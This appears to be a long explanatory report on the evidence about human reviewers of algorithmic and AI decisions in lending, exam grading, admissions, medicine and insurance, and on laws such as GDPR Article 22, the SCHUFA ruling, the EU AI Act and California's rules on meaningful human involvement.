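The best evidence for keeping a person in credit decisions comes from loans to private firms with little public information about them, when the lender deals with them directly. Small-business loans are a reasonable second candidate, provided the loan officer speaks to the applicant and has no personal tie or sales target that rewards approving a bad loan. Microloan evaluators have also helped by correcting a small number of contradictory recommendations.

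For car loans, human underwriters did no better than a formula on easy applications and worse on hard ones. So having little information about an applicant is not enough reason to send the application to a person. A supplier who hears a customer's plans can add information, but an underwriter who only rereads the file has to guess from the same few facts the machine uses. None of these experiments tested mortgages or credit cards, so they do not establish that a reviewer helps there.

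The officers' advantage may also shrink. The lending systems whose methods these researchers describe used regressions, neural networks or decision trees, not language models that can read an officer's notes. Chen and colleagues themselves used a small language model to sort the notes by topic. A lender could now give such notes to its AI system, or have a voice agent ask about the lawsuit, but someone would still have to judge whether the two daughters would pay.

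## What has happened when schools and universities use AI to grade and select?

Evidence from education shows more about when people follow a machine than about whether the person or the machine was right, because nothing that happens later shows what grade an essay deserved or which applicant a university should have admitted.

### England's A-level grades in 2020

In March 2020, the pandemic led the UK government to cancel that summer's school exams, including A levels, which English universities use to choose among school-leavers. Ofqual, England's exams regulator, had to find another way to award more than 700,000 A-level grades. It chose a statistical formula, which was far simpler than most AI systems but raised the same questions about human review.

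Ofqual first asked teachers to estimate the grade each student would most likely have achieved and to rank the students in each subject. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), awarding the teachers' grades would have raised the share of A*s, the top grade, from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how their students would do on a good day. Some teachers were also more generous than others. Ofqual's chair argued in *Written submission from Roger Taylor, Chair of Ofqual* that relying on teachers alone might also worsen social disadvantage.

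The formula predicted what share of a school's students would reach each grade or better:

predicted share = past share + match rate × (expected share this year − expected share in past years)

The past share came from the school's own recent results in the subject. The two expected shares came from national data on how students with similar results at 16 did at A level. The match rate was the proportion of students whose earlier results Ofqual could find. Ofqual used the lower of the figures for past and current students.

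In Ofqual's worked example, a school has 35 students in a subject, and 42.7% of its students in the previous three years got a B or better. National data would have predicted 38.3% for those earlier students and 43.7% for this year's stronger class, a difference of 5.4 points. With a match rate of 0.89, the predicted share is 42.7 + 0.89 × 5.4, or about 47.5%, so the top 17 students in the teachers' ranking get a B or better and the 18th gets a C. The student ranked last fails, largely because 4 of the school's 89 earlier students failed.

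In a class of this size, the teachers' grades had no effect. A student's own earlier results counted only as part of the class's profile. If the student ranked last had done work worth a C, the formula could not take that into account. Ofqual also decided not to account for improvement in a school's results over time, so a school that had recently got much better was still tied to its older grades.

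Past results are a poor guide to the grades of a handful of students, so Ofqual treated small classes differently. It measured class size by the harmonic mean of the number of students entered this year and the number in the past data, an average that stays closer to the smaller number. Students got their teachers' grades if the result was below 5, the formula's grades if it was above 15, and a mix of the two in between. A school with 6 students this year and 30 in the past data had a harmonic mean of 10, so the formula and the teachers' grades had equal weight.

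Because teachers tended to be generous, students in small classes had an advantage. The share of grades at A or above rose by 13.3 percentage points in German, which many schools teach to only a few students, but by 0.5 points in psychology. It rose by 4.7 points at private schools and by 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges. Small classes probably explain part of the difference between school types, although Ofqual attributed it to the kind of variation seen in a typical year.

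The formula lowered 39.1% of the teachers' A-level grades, or about 281,000, and raised only 2.2%. Most of the lowered grades fell by one grade, but about 25,000 fell by two or more. When Ofqual tested its method on 2019 results, the predictions were within one grade for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 subjects, but a student can lose her university place if her result is one grade too low.

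### Why the government withdrew the results

A few days after students received their results in mid-August, Taylor announced in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* that the teachers' grades would replace the formula's. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson (2020), said the process had produced more inconsistency and unfairness than appeals could reasonably resolve. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had used similar methods, and they also went back to grades based on what schools had submitted.

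The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* reviewed what went wrong in all four countries. The exam regulators had checked the overall results carefully and found that gaps between richer and poorer students had not widened. But they had done little human review of individual results before releasing them, because they expected appeals to deal with any problems. News reports then focused on students whose grades were far below their teachers' predictions. The Office considered this predictable and thought the regulators should have examined such cases beforehand.

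Reviewing all 281,000 lowered grades might have been impractical, but Ofqual could have started with the largest reductions. If each review took half an hour, 100 examiners would have needed just over three weeks to check the 25,000 grades that fell by two or more against mock exams and coursework. Schools had submitted their grades in early June, about ten weeks before results day. Such a review would still have missed most of the students whose grades were lowered, because their grades fell by only one.

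In the reversal, Ofqual gave each student the higher of the teacher's grade and the formula's, still without reviewing cases individually. This helped students whom the formula had marked down because of their school's history, but it also kept every grade a teacher had set too high. The share of A*s rose to at least 13.9%, and students with cautious teachers were again at a disadvantage compared with those whose teachers were generous.

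### Admissions officers who saw only one score

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* reports a field experiment at a US university that admitted 5.4% of the 19,545 applicants in the study during the 2022 admissions cycle. Admissions officers read each application alongside a score from 1 to 10 for the applicant's likelihood of admission, based on the university's past decisions.

The researchers built two models that were about equally accurate but were trained on slightly different years of data. The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants, most often those in the middle of the range. The officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random. They did not know which model had produced it, and the screen did not show how uncertain it was.

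Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, the university admitted about 4.4% of those shown with the higher score and 4.0% of those shown with the lower one. The difference could easily be due to chance, and larger disagreements between the models did not produce consistently larger effects. The data rule out an average effect much larger than one percentage point, but because only about 4% of applicants get in, a one-point effect would mean a quarter more admissions.

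Still, these officers did not follow the score the way participants in Wilson's hiring experiment followed biased recommendations. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, not as a recommendation, and never used it as a cut-off. The officers also had recommendation letters, which the models lacked. They may have given the score little weight, or used it but ignored small differences. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

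The experiment also does not show whether the officers chose better students than the models would have, or whether telling officers about uncertainty would help, since none of them received such a warning. It does suggest that an applicant's chances did not depend much on which of two similar models the university used, though they may still have depended on which officer read the application.

### Teachers who let harsh marks stand

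Teachers reviewing a proposed mark were less independent. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI system had. The mark was always wrong, and teachers could work out the right one from a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct. The proposed mark was too harsh for half the teachers, who saw an exercise that deserved 8, and too lenient for the other half, who saw one that deserved 2.

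The researchers measured a "grading fairness gap", which is how far the teacher's final mark was from the correct one. A teacher who gave 6 to work that deserved 8 had a gap of 2. Despite its name, the measure does not compare groups of students, such as rich and poor or boys and girls.

When the proposed mark was too harsh, the gap was an estimated 22% larger if teachers believed the mark came from AI rather than a colleague. This estimate adjusts for differences in teachers' subjects, regions and backgrounds. Without this adjustment, the average gap was 1.58 points for marks attributed to AI and 1.38 for marks attributed to a colleague, a difference of about 14%. When the proposed mark was too lenient, its stated source made no detectable difference.

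Even when teachers thought a colleague rather than an AI had given the harsh mark, their own marks were still 1.38 points off on average, although they had the information they needed. Replacing the AI with a human first marker would therefore have removed only a small part of the error.

Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, suggests in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people see strictness in an AI system as a sign of competence. The evidence for this is tentative. Teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague whether or not the mark was harsh, though the difference was smaller when it was. They also gave these ratings after choosing their own mark, so some may have been justifying that choice.

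The AI label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. It had no clear effect on older teachers, science teachers or those less comfortable with technology, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that all these groups differ. Still, a school should not assume that its most enthusiastic AI users will be its best reviewers.

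No real student's grade depended on the answers, and each teacher marked only one exercise. Real marking is also harder, because teachers aren't given a list of which answers are correct. Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that this uncertainty could make teachers either rely more on the AI or think harder for themselves.

### AI markers and essay readers in practice

Exam authorities have taken different approaches to AI marking. In 2024, Ofqual held that exam boards could not use AI as the only marker of a student's work. That year, Texas began using software to score most of the written answers in its state school tests. People rescored about a quarter of them, including answers on which the software had low confidence, a form of selective review.

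Evaluators often test an AI marker by checking whether it agrees with a human marker as closely as two human markers agree with each other. In some subjects that is a low standard. Ofqual estimated in 2018 that a student's chance of getting the grade that senior examiners would have given ranged from 96% in maths to 52% in English language and literature. At the English rate, an AI marker that was only as accurate as the human markers would give nearly half the students a different grade from the senior examiners'. Agreement can also conceal a shared bias. If human markers overrate long essays, an AI trained on their marks will probably do the same, which will increase its agreement with them.

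US universities have begun to use AI to read application essays. Virginia Tech received a record 57,622 first-year applications for autumn 2025. Until then, two people had scored each essay on a 12-point scale, and a third read it if their scores differed by more than four points. The university replaced one reader with a language model and lowered the limit to two points (Virginia Tech, 2025). If the human reader gives an essay 5 and the AI gives it 8, a second person now reads it. Under the old rule, a three-point difference didn't require another reader. According to Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025), the AI only confirms the human reader's score, and staff make all admissions decisions.

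The reviewer's task is easier here than in the Greek experiment. She scores the essay herself, and a large difference from the AI's score automatically brings in someone else, so she doesn't have to notice that a proposed mark is wrong. This depends on her scoring the essay before she sees the AI's score and not changing hers afterwards. In the heart-sound trial, many doctors did change their answers. The arrangement also cannot catch mistakes that she and the AI both make. To find those, the university would need a second person to read some of the essays on which they agreed.

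Other universities use AI less openly or are waiting to see what happens. The University of North Carolina updated its admissions website after being criticised for using AI to evaluate applicants' writing, according to Fortune (2025). The website says that AI provides "data points" about essays and transcripts, while trained people evaluate every application. Juan Espinoza, who runs enrolment at Virginia Tech, told Fortune that several colleges were interested in the university's system but worried about a backlash. Bloomberg Government's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) reports that the California Institute of Technology was also using AI in admissions by January 2026.

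### Mistakes in the student's favour

Students have a reason to challenge marks that are too low, but not marks that are too high, so a system that relies on appeals will correct only the first kind of mistake. England's remedy in 2020 went further, since it could only raise grades. When places are limited, a student can lose a place to someone whose grade is too high.

Reviewers do not necessarily make up for this. The Greek teachers' marks were on average 1.8 to 1.9 points further from the correct mark when the proposed mark was too lenient than when it was too harsh. They corrected overly harsh marks less fully when they thought the marks came from AI.

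Teachers are sometimes lenient on purpose. Among the teachers who commented on their reservations about AI grading, three in four objected that it could not take account of a student's circumstances, such as illness or abuse at home. One asked how to grade a child who would be "married off at 12" if held back a year. Raising that child's mark might be right, but the mark would no longer show what the child had learned. If the school has the authority, it could record the true mark and have a person decide to move the child up anyway.

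## What has happened when doctors and insurers use AI?

Later events often show whether a diagnosis was right. If a radiologist judges a mammogram clear and the woman finds a lump a year later, a colleague can re-examine the image. Medicine also has a long tradition of randomised trials, so there is better evidence about people using AI for diagnosis than about recruiters or teachers using it. Much less is known about insurers' refusals to pay for care, and most of the evidence comes from journalists, lawsuits and audits.

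### Breast screening with fewer readers

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether one would usually be enough with AI's help. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software estimated each woman's risk of cancer from her images and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of the examinations, and two read the riskiest. According to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, earlier results showed that AI-supported screening reduced reading work by 44% and found 29% more cancers, with no increase in false alarms.

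Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which screening misses and which come to light before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results: 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 women against 93. Chance could explain the difference, but the trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse. The plausible range ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

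This is strong evidence that a screening programme can manage with fewer human readings. The trial did not test whether a programme can manage with none, because at least one radiologist read each mammogram.

The software's mistakes can also mislead the remaining radiologist. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, describes a test with 60 mammograms, including 14 on which the AI had missed something. On such cases, radiologists working without AI had 32% higher sensitivity than those using it. The test contained far more AI errors than a clinic would see, so it does not contradict the Swedish result. A programme that uses AI can find more cancers overall even if some women would have done better with a radiologist working without it.

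### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at how doctors use AI predictions. The researchers hired 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists saw the X-rays alone, with an AI system's estimate of the probability of each condition, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

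The AI system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, even though it used only the X-ray. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions made radiologists more accurate when they strongly indicated that a condition was absent and less accurate when they were uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out. Clinical history, by contrast, brought radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the specialists' opinion.

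Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, which alone would only have reduced its benefit. They also treated the prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. Suppose a radiologist starts with even odds that a patient has a condition, and a shadow on the X-ray moves her to 3 to 1. The AI also reports 3 to 1. If the AI had separate evidence, she could multiply the odds to get 9 to 1, or 90%. But if it is responding to the same shadow, she should stay at 3 to 1, or 75%.

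A perfect combination of the two sources would have beaten 86% of the radiologists. Because the radiologists did not combine them well, the researchers calculate that a hospital would usually do best to give each case either to the AI or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. But the argument for the unaided radiologist rests largely on her access to the clinical history. The system in the experiment was an image classifier first published in 2019, while current models can read a patient's notes as well as the X-ray.

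Radiologists may come to accept AI findings more readily in daily work. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system as it introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software flagged, and by the second year, 12%. They might have learned when to trust the software, or they might have stopped checking it. It is reassuring that patient deaths did not change, even though each radiologist's monthly workload nearly doubled, but death counts would not show how many patients took blood thinners for a clot they never had.

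### Training doctors to question AI

Hospitals often propose training as a remedy. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. For half of them, the researchers put deliberate errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for those given only sound advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

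That average covers all six cases. If the flawed advice did harm only in the three cases where it appeared, the loss on those was about twice as large. The trial shows that doctors were still vulnerable to flawed advice after 20 hours of training. It had no group without training and no group without AI, so it does not show that the training was useless or that doctors would have done better alone.

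Seeing how patients fare may not help doctors notice an AI system's mistakes either. In two experiments described in Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026), doctors treated imaginary patients whom an AI system had wrongly sorted into groups of high and low sensitivity to a drug. The drug worked equally well in both groups, but the doctors judged it more effective in the group labelled highly sensitive. In the second experiment the drug did nothing, and the doctors still did not notice. Doctors would know more about a real drug they had prescribed for years, so the effect may be weaker in practice.

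### The dispute over AI working alone

*Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 studies from clinical settings and found that AI can improve doctors' performance, but that doctors and AI together rarely achieve what their separate strengths would allow. On average, teams did no better than the AI alone, which is consistent with Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that adding a person to a better-performing AI made results worse. Teams did better when doctors saw the case and the AI's output at the same time.

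Based on this evidence, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors expect AI working alone to provide better care than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI, at five mental tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. In their essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026, they say they think language models already match or beat doctors at all five. If they are right, a doctor who checks the AI's work for errors would be more likely to add errors than remove them.

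Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) presents evidence that AI can outperform doctors and ordinary care. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 doctors did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. In a test of 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system solved about four times as many as doctors did, although the doctors could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In a trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under ordinary care.

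A 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues more directly tested the claim about doctors and AI together. Fifty doctors worked on difficult written cases, and half of the doctors could use GPT-4. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the others. GPT-4 alone, with instructions the researchers had written, scored 92%, but the doctors who had access to it mostly did not use its better answers.

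The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, rejected the essay's conclusion. Its chief executive, John Whyte, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. His question about preferences is fair, but the essay is about results, and its authors accept that much emergency care has to be done by hand. In a survey reported in EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, 99% of doctors said they should keep final authority over AI recommendations. Doctors have an obvious interest in the matter, as do two of the essay's authors. Neal Khosla runs an AI healthcare company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

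Sumant Ranji, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, raises a stronger objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*: most of the studies measure steps in care, such as naming the right diagnosis, and often use simulated patients. Decades of attempts to improve hospitals have shown that improving these steps does not always make patients healthier. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, where a language model improved the staff's records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce the number of treatments that failed.

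The Kenyan trial is consistent with both sides' arguments. It shows that better paperwork may leave patients no healthier, as Ranji argues. But the AI was advising clinicians, so the result also fits the essay's claim that little of a model's ability reaches the patient when a person makes the final decision. A trial that could settle the question would randomly assign real patients to a doctor, a doctor with AI, or AI alone. Few health systems could run one now. The medical reference service epocrates notes that insurers have no way to pay for care delivered without a clinician, and that liability rules assume a person is supervising.

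Even so, the essay's prediction is plausible for some tasks. The studies it cites used old models, and those available in late 2026 are considerably stronger. Nothing suggests that doctors have become better at knowing when to overrule the models.

### Colonoscopy without the machine

The best-known evidence that doctors lose skills when they rely on AI, known as deskilling, comes from four centres in Poland that began using AI to spot polyps during colonoscopy in late 2021. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), whose study is reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648. The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than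 2,000 colonoscopies each.

The study cannot show that AI caused the fall of a fifth in three months, which would be alarming if it did. The patient groups before and after AI arrived differed in sex and in the use of sedation. The researchers adjusted for the differences they measured, but there may be others. After AI arrived, centres were supposed to choose at random whether to use it, but Zhou notes that it is unclear whether every patient in the later group was assigned this way. The study did not report how long doctors spent examining the bowel as they withdrew the instrument, which strongly affects what they find. There were too few procedures to tell whether most doctors got worse or only a few did. The number of advanced growths found per patient hardly changed.

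Doctors do find adenomas in more patients when they use AI: 44.7%, compared with 36.7% without it, across 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that deskilling may explain some of this gap, because doctors in the comparison groups may have become used to AI and lost some of their skill without it. If a hospital always has the software running, a decline in its doctors' unaided skill matters little unless the software fails or misses an unusual growth.

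### Care without a doctor on each case

Some diagnostic software is already used without a doctor interpreting the images. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. A nurse or assistant takes the pictures in an ordinary clinic, and the software recommends either a referral to an eye specialist or another screening in a year. In the 900-patient trial behind the authorisation, the system detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others.

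It therefore missed about one case in eight, and a good specialist might miss fewer. But many people with diabetes never see a specialist for this check, so their alternative to the machine is no examination. In a later trial with young people, everyone offered the automated examination completed it during their visit, while only 22% of those referred to an eye doctor completed one. The company that makes the software has also accepted liability for its diagnoses, so a patient harmed by one can claim compensation even if no doctor signed the result.

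In January 2026, Utah let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law technically forbid this, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it will not intervene. The AI questions the patient and checks her past prescriptions. It cannot prescribe a new drug or renew controlled substances.

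In August 2026, a doctor was still approving every renewal in Doctronic's Utah prescription pilot, although news reports often describe the AI system as autonomous. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains that the company will check only 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a doctor. Out of 1,000 requests, doctors would have agreed with about 655 of the AI's 720 recommended renewals and wanted more information on the other 65. A second doctor reviewed those 65 and thought most could go ahead, leaving about 22 that neither doctor approved. Doctors thought 87 of the 280 requests that the AI passed to them had not needed to be passed on.

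These figures measure how often the doctors agreed with the AI, not whether it was safe. The doctors worked for Doctronic and relied on the information the AI had collected, so they could not notice a symptom it had failed to ask about. The State of Utah says in *Healthcare AI* that the doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and it has begun an independent evaluation. About three months after the launch, the state's AI office had heard of no serious safety incidents, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. By then there had been only a small number of renewals, and a doctor had approved every one.

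In April 2026, the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to stop. The board argued that a renewal calls for a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects and drug interactions, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The AI office replied in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that patients often do not get such an assessment now. A covering doctor may work through a queue of requests with little attention to recent tests, and pharmacists in most states can issue some emergency refills from dispensing records alone. The office admits that national data on how closely doctors review renewal requests are limited. It also concedes that missing information matters most for long-term conditions, which are the kind the pilot covers.

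The memorandum proposed stricter rules for riskier drugs. Patients on certain blood thinners would have to answer questions about bleeding before each refill, and would be sent to a doctor if any answer was worrying. It also found that Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped some claims at the greater of $200 or six months' fees. The office wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the cap lifted for renewals. Without those changes, patients might have been unable to hold anyone responsible for a prescription issued by a machine.

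According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a second Utah pilot, for psychiatric drugs, passes patients to a clinician if they report suicidal thoughts or ask for a person. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October the state had four such pilots and two large health systems had joined.

### Refusals at 1.2 seconds each

Utah's pilot lets software approve cases and sends doubtful ones to a doctor. US health insurers, by contrast, have used software to help them deny coverage. An insurer may refuse to approve a treatment in advance, or to pay for it afterwards, on the grounds that it was not medically necessary. Many states require a doctor to make that judgment.

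In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported on a system at the insurer Cigna that compared each diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures the company accepted for it. When a claim did not match the list, the system sent it to a company doctor to refuse. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said staff could submit 50 refusals in ten seconds without opening a file. The company expected only about 5% of patients to appeal.

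Cigna replied that the system was simple sorting software and not AI, that it covered mostly inexpensive tests, and that patients had already received the care before the review. All of this may be true, but some of those patients then had to pay the bill, and the doctor's role would have been the same with a more sophisticated model.

In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, over its use of an algorithm called nH Predict. The algorithm estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The two patients had Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run version of the US government's health insurance for older people. The families allege that UnitedHealth stopped paying for care when the predicted time ran out, even when patients' own doctors said they needed longer.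 UnitedHealth says the algorithm only guides staff and that doctors make the coverage decisions.

STAT, a health news site, reported that managers told employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. Employees were formally free to depart from the algorithm, much as Poland's employment advisers were, but if the report is right, they would have missed their target by doing so.

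The lawsuit also alleges that 90% of the algorithm's refusals are wrong, based on how often patients win on appeal. This is weak evidence, because very few patients appeal and those who do probably have better cases than the rest. A random sample gives a more reliable figure. The US health department's inspector general had doctors re-examine a sample of Medicare Advantage refusals from 2019, and found that 13% of refusals of advance approval were for treatment that met Medicare's coverage rules and should have been approved.

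In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let the families argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contract. The company had said in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The case therefore depends partly on whether the company's doctors made those decisions or only signed off on a prediction, which the judge did not resolve.

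### A signature without an examination

Regulators have responded mainly by specifying who must make the decision to refuse care. Since 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have been required to consider each patient's circumstances and to have a physician or other suitable health professional review any refusal based on medical necessity. The agency that runs Medicare has said that an algorithm may assist, but its prediction alone is not enough to end a patient's care. A California law in force since January 2025 allows only a licensed physician or other qualified professional to refuse, delay or change care on medical grounds. Texas goes further and bars automated systems from making such refusals, even in part.

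Licensed doctors signed Cigna's refusals, so a rule about who signs would not have prevented them. Arizona's law, which took effect in July 2026, addresses the problem more directly by requiring an insurer's medical director to review each refusal individually, use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. To enforce that, a regulator would need to know how long reviewers spend on each case, which files they open and how often they reject a proposed refusal. If a doctor approves all 10,000 refusals a system proposes, the system might be perfect, but more likely she isn't reading them.

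A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a case can correct almost no errors, so the patient gains almost nothing from her review. The insurer benefits because it can present a mismatch between two codes as a doctor's opinion. The patient may then be less likely to challenge the refusal, and if it turns out to be wrong, it has the doctor's signature on it. In the ICO's terms, this would be a solely automated decision despite the doctor's involvement.

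If Utah's AI office is right, doctors also approve refills without much examination, but a hasty approval has different consequences from a hasty refusal. Most patients who ask to continue a familiar drug should get it, and a pharmacist sees the prescription next. When an insurer wrongly refuses care, the patient has to find the mistake herself, often while she is ill. This is a reason to let software approve care more freely than it refuses it, as the California law does by reserving only adverse decisions for clinicians.

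The reviewer's employer matters as well. In January 2026, Medicare began a pilot in six states in which technology companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments under the traditional, government-run programme. Only a licensed clinician may refuse a request. The companies earn a share of the money saved by refusals, adjusted for how well the companies perform. The clinicians who are meant to check the software therefore work for businesses that are paid more when those clinicians agree with it that a request should be refused.

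## What do laws require of the human reviewer?

Rules on who may refuse medical care are a small part of the law on human reviewers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies on how people should oversee algorithms that governments use. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned American tools that score criminal defendants or families reported for child neglect. Some of the policies also covered private companies.

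Green found that the policies took three approaches. One, taken by twenty policies, was to restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Many of these policies were modelled on the EU's GDPR, and twelve of the twenty gave people a right to have a person review the decision afterwards.

Fourteen policies emphasised human discretion. A Canadian directive, for example, requires a person to make a federal agency's final decision when it is likely to have a high impact. Ten of the 14 were the documents about American scoring tools, whose developers and users pointed to discretion when the tools were criticised.

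The other seven called for "meaningful" human input, since a clerk who clicks a button can formally satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions. None defined the word precisely, but Green found three elements in them: the reviewer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must consider all the relevant information instead of depending on its output. Some newer laws turn these elements into tests.

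### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

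A company could try to avoid all this by adding a person to the process. European data protection authorities responded in 2018 guidance that human oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The EU's highest court went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. She asked SCHUFA how it calculated the score, but it withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that the lender had made the decision.

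The court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. Otherwise applicants might get no explanation of their score, because the lender could not explain it and the credit bureau would not have to.

After this ruling, Article 22 can apply even when a loan officer makes the final decision. If she nearly always refuses people with low scores, the score itself may count as the decision. The court did not specify how much reliance on the score is too much. Its ruling concerned credit scores, but the same reasoning might apply to a company that sells rankings of job applicants, which would put that company in a position similar to Workday's in the American lawsuit.

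In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing the Article 22 right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. A company could also rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision, so a bank would no longer have to argue that its loan officers could not make it. Article 22 applies unchanged unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt the proposal.

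The UK has already loosened its version. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations can make most significant decisions solely by automated means if they provide safeguards. They must tell the person about the decision, let her comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so a token signature should not exempt a decision from these rules. British employers have less reason than German ones to pretend that a person decided, but a human may now become involved only after an applicant has been refused.

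### The AI Act and automation bias

Unlike Article 22, which regulates decisions, the EU's AI Act mainly regulates the systems behind them. The Act treats most AI systems for screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness or deciding university admissions as high-risk. Its Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Another article requires employers, banks and other users to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

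Article 14 also names automation bias, requiring that overseers be able to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely on the system too much. Awareness alone is unlikely to be enough, since flawed advice still misled the trained doctors in Qazi's trial. The article's duty on developers may be more useful, because developers control what the reviewer sees and how easily she can disagree.

These duties were due to apply to hiring and credit systems from August 2026, but a regulation adopted that year moved the date to December 2027. In the meantime, Article 22 still gives applicants in the EU some protection.

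### California's test of involvement

Two American states have rules that take effect on 1 January 2027. California's are regulations under its consumer privacy law, and they apply only if a business makes a significant decision without human involvement. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), human involvement requires a reviewer who understands what the output means and how to use it, examines it together with the other relevant facts, and has the power to reach a different decision as a result. These requirements are close to the three elements that Green found in earlier policies.

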